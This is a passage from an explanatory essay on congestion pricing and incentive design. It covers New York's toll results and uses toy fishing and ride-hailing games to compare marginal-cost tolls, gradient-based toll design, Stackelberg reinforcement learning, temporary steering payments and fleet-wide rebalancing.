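The MTA concludes that the toll did not substantially change taxi activity, which was the aim of the per-trip charge. Yellow taxi trips began to jump in March 2024, before the toll, and one likely reason is that ride-hailing apps can now send passengers to yellow taxis. Subway ridership was also rising before the toll.

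More recent counts are consistent with the toll's incentives. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) finds that weekday entries from March to mid-September 2026 were 3.4 per cent lower than a year earlier. Entries by cars, pickups and vans, which pay on entry, fell by 7 per cent. Entries by taxis and for-hire cars, which mostly do not pay on entry, rose by 2 per cent and now make up more than a third of the total. Other trends may have contributed to these year-on-year changes. Evidence on speed inside the zone is mixed. A city indicator based on yellow taxis fell to a record low of 6.5 miles per hour, while a study using Google Maps data estimates that traffic is about 11 per cent faster than it would have been without the toll.

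Car drivers respond to the toll. In the Transportation Research Board's webinar slides *New York City Congestion Pricing* (2026), Adam Schmidt of the Citizens Budget Commission shows that entries jump just before the peak rate starts at 5 a.m. and again when it ends at 9 p.m.

In the same slides, the policy analyst Charles Komanoff criticises the flat charge per trip and proposes charging taxis 15 cents and app-based cars 30 cents for each minute in the zone. These rates would replace both the new charge and an older surcharge and raise the same amount of money. His own traffic model predicts that speeds in the zone would then be 6.4 per cent higher than without any charge, compared with 4.3 per cent under the present system.

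By Komanoff's figures, taxis and app-based cars account for nearly half of all miles driven in the zone. According to the MTA, they spend about a third of their miles looking for passengers. Empty cruising may therefore make up about a sixth of the zone's traffic. Shou and Di's toll targets this cruising, but the real charge does not.

### Charging for the harm done to others

A planner who knows the game well enough can calculate the right toll instead of searching for it. A marginal-cost toll equals the harm that one more agent does to all the others. At the fishing fleet's social optimum, with 37.5 per cent of the boats at the near lake, that harm is 3. After a toll of 3, boats there earn 4, the same as at the far lake, so the optimum becomes an equilibrium.

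The toll raises $3 \times 0.375 = 1.125$ per boat, which is exactly the optimum's gain over the old equilibrium. Every boat still keeps 4, so the fleet gains only if the planner returns the money, and the refund must not depend on which lake a boat chose. New York raised \$578 million from its toll in 2025 and spends the revenue on public transport, so drivers who still pay benefit from any faster roads but get no refund.

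In the hundred-driver game, the exact marginal-cost toll would take all of the drivers' fares. There are 100 drivers for 70 requests, so at the optimum one more driver in either zone adds nothing to total fares and only takes fares from others. Drivers choose by comparing zones, so only the difference between the tolls affects their choice. A \$1.35 fee for entering the \$10 zone is enough to keep the split at 80 to 20, and it raises \$108, the same as the service charge.

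Zhang and colleagues apply the idea to ride-hailing drivers who plan over many steps. They prove that if each driver maximises a "cooperative reward" instead of personal income, their separate choices produce the best outcome for the whole system. When demand surges in one place, the cooperative rewards rise there much as surge prices do, but they also rise far away. This suggests that raising pay only near a stadium after a concert covers too small an area.

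A planner may instead have a target, such as a minimum number of drivers in each district. *Tolling for Constraint Satisfaction in Markov Decision Process Congestion Games* (2019) derives reward changes that move the equilibrium to meet such targets, and uses ride-sharing drivers as an example. Requiring at least 20 drivers in the \$4.90 zone leads to the same \$1.35 fee.

Under these tolls, agents have no reason to deviate from the choice the planner wants, since it also gives them the highest reward. The tolls are hard to set because the planner has to know how much each additional agent reduces the others' rewards in every place and at every time, including later effects in other places.

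### Following the gradient through the equilibrium

Bayesian optimisation works well for one or two numbers, but a toll could differ by street, hour and type of vehicle. With hundreds of numbers to set, the planner needs to know whether to raise or lower each one. *Scalable Neural Incentive Design with Parameterized Mean-Field Approximation* (Corecco, Thoma and colleagues, 2025) computes this by differentiating through the process that finds the equilibrium.

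In the fishing fleet example, a toll $t$ on the near lake makes the equilibrium share there $m = (6-t)/8$, so each unit of toll lowers the share by one eighth. The derivative of the average catch with respect to $m$ is $6 - 16m$. Without a toll, $m = 0.75$, so introducing one raises the average catch at an initial rate of $(6 - 12) \times (-\tfrac18) = 0.75$ per unit of toll. The planner should raise the toll until this rate reaches zero, at $t = 3$.

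Most games have no formula for the equilibrium, so the algorithm, AMID (adjoint mean-field incentive design), uses an iterative solver. Let $\zeta$ be the scores that determine the agents' softmax policy, and let $\theta$ stand for all the planner's choices. Online mirror descent with an entropy bonus of weight $\tau$ and step size $\eta$ repeats

$$\zeta \leftarrow (1-\eta\tau)\,\zeta + \eta\, q_\theta(\zeta),$$

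where $q_\theta(\zeta)$ contains the action values when everybody follows the current policy. After $T$ repetitions, the policy is close to an equilibrium. Each repetition is differentiable, so the chain rule links the planner's final score back to every entry of $\theta$. Storing all the repetitions would need memory proportional to $T$. AMID needs memory proportional to $\sqrt T$, which saved up to 80 per cent in practice.

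Corecco and colleagues also prove that a design for the infinite population carries over to $N$ agents when rewards and movement are Lipschitz. The agents' exploitability and the planner's loss are both at most of order $1/\sqrt N$. They prove the same rate for a type of sequential auction, whose rules are not Lipschitz because a slightly higher bid can turn a loss into a win. In their experiments, auctions with rules set by a neural network earned substantially more revenue than standard first-price auctions. They also used AMID to set congestion prices in the beach bar game.

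The gradients are guaranteed only if the solver converges and the action values react weakly enough to the policy relative to $\tau$. In the fishing game, this condition requires $\tau$ above about 1.9, and at that level the entropy bonus already moves the equilibrium share from 0.75 to about 0.63. If a game has several equilibria, the gradient describes only the one the solver reaches, and a toll that suits that equilibrium may not suit the others.

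AMID also needs a differentiable model of the game, while Bayesian optimisation needs only a simulator. As with any toll, the agents pay and still follow their own interest, but they will respond as predicted only if they learn something close to the equilibrium the solver found.

### A planner that learns at the same time

A fixed formula for the charge cannot react to everything that happens during the day. In *Transition-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Stackelberg Mean-Field Games*, Li, Yu and colleagues model the platform as the leader in a Stackelberg game, where a leader commits to a policy and followers respond to it. The platform observes how many drivers are in each district and sets charges at every step, while the drivers learn where to go. Platform and drivers update their policies together, which avoids a complete training run for every candidate charge.

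They also reduce the computation needed for simulation. During the first part of training, a network learns how drivers move between districts. The algorithm then computes the new distribution of drivers directly, so the amount of computation depends on the number of districts, not the number of drivers.

Li and colleagues tested this with taxi orders from Manhattan. They evaluated each platform policy by holding it fixed and retraining the drivers. With 1,000 drivers, the share of requests served rose from 81 per cent without charges to 88 per cent with them. With 100,000 drivers, far more than Manhattan's roughly 13,000 active taxis, it rose from 82 to 94 per cent.

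The results depended heavily on the platform's starting policy. With 100,000 drivers, the basic version reached 90 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 7 points over five runs. Adding an entropy bonus and limiting the size of the network's weights produced the stable 94 per cent. The charge is meant to change drivers' behaviour, but the platform's update treats their current policy as fixed and so leaves out how they will respond to a different charge. This is one possible source of the instability.

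Li and colleagues assume that drivers dislike crowds and that the crowd does not affect how drivers move, so the drivers have only one equilibrium for any platform policy. The second assumption is doubtful for taxis, since whether a driver leaves with a passenger depends on how many others are competing. The platform's goal is only to serve requests, so nothing in that goal limits how much drivers pay.

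### Temporary payments

Corecco and colleagues distinguish reward design from steering, in which a planner influences agents while they learn so that they reach a good equilibrium. Researchers first studied steering for ordinary learners and later extended it to mean-field games.

Steering suits the earlier choice between two tools, in which the new tool gives 2 at the start of training and the old one gives 3. A bonus of 1.10 for using the new tool raises its initial value to 3.10, and that value increases as more agents switch. Once more than three quarters use it, the planner can remove the bonus, and no agent will have a reason to switch back.

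The planner pays the bonus only temporarily, but has to know that the better equilibrium exists and track how many agents have switched, because ending the bonus too early would send them back to the old tool. A temporary payment would not work in the hundred-driver game, where spreading out is not an equilibrium without a charge. The drivers would return to the \$10 zone as soon as the payment stopped.

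### Training on the common reward

A company that controls all the vehicles can leave the payoffs unchanged and train a shared policy to maximise the fleet's total payoff, as in mean-field control. *Scalable Ride-Sourcing Vehicle Rebalancing with Service Accessibility Guarantee* (Jusup, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for a simulated fleet in Shenzhen, where the platform has every vehicle's exact location and the vehicles cooperate. The method handles tens of thousands of vehicles, and training takes about as long as a conventional optimiser needs to decide once where to send them.

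Fleets that maximise total revenue or trips can neglect some passengers, because they tend to send empty cars to busy districts, where each car adds most to the total. Jusup and colleagues therefore require a minimum level of service everywhere by restricting how the policy may distribute vehicles. In their simulations, the method met this requirement and beat standard approaches on measures such as requests served and pick-up distance.

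Human drivers might not follow such a policy. In the hundred-driver game, a driver whom the platform sends to the \$4.90 zone could gain \$1.27 by going to the \$10 zone. Shou and Di reject common rewards because drivers care about their own income and may ignore a policy trained for something else. If the platform pooled the fares and paid everyone \$5.98, drivers would have no reason to ignore its instructions, but they would also earn the same if they stopped looking for passengers. Driverless cars avoid the problem because their owner receives all the fares, although two companies with separate fleets would still compete for the same zone.
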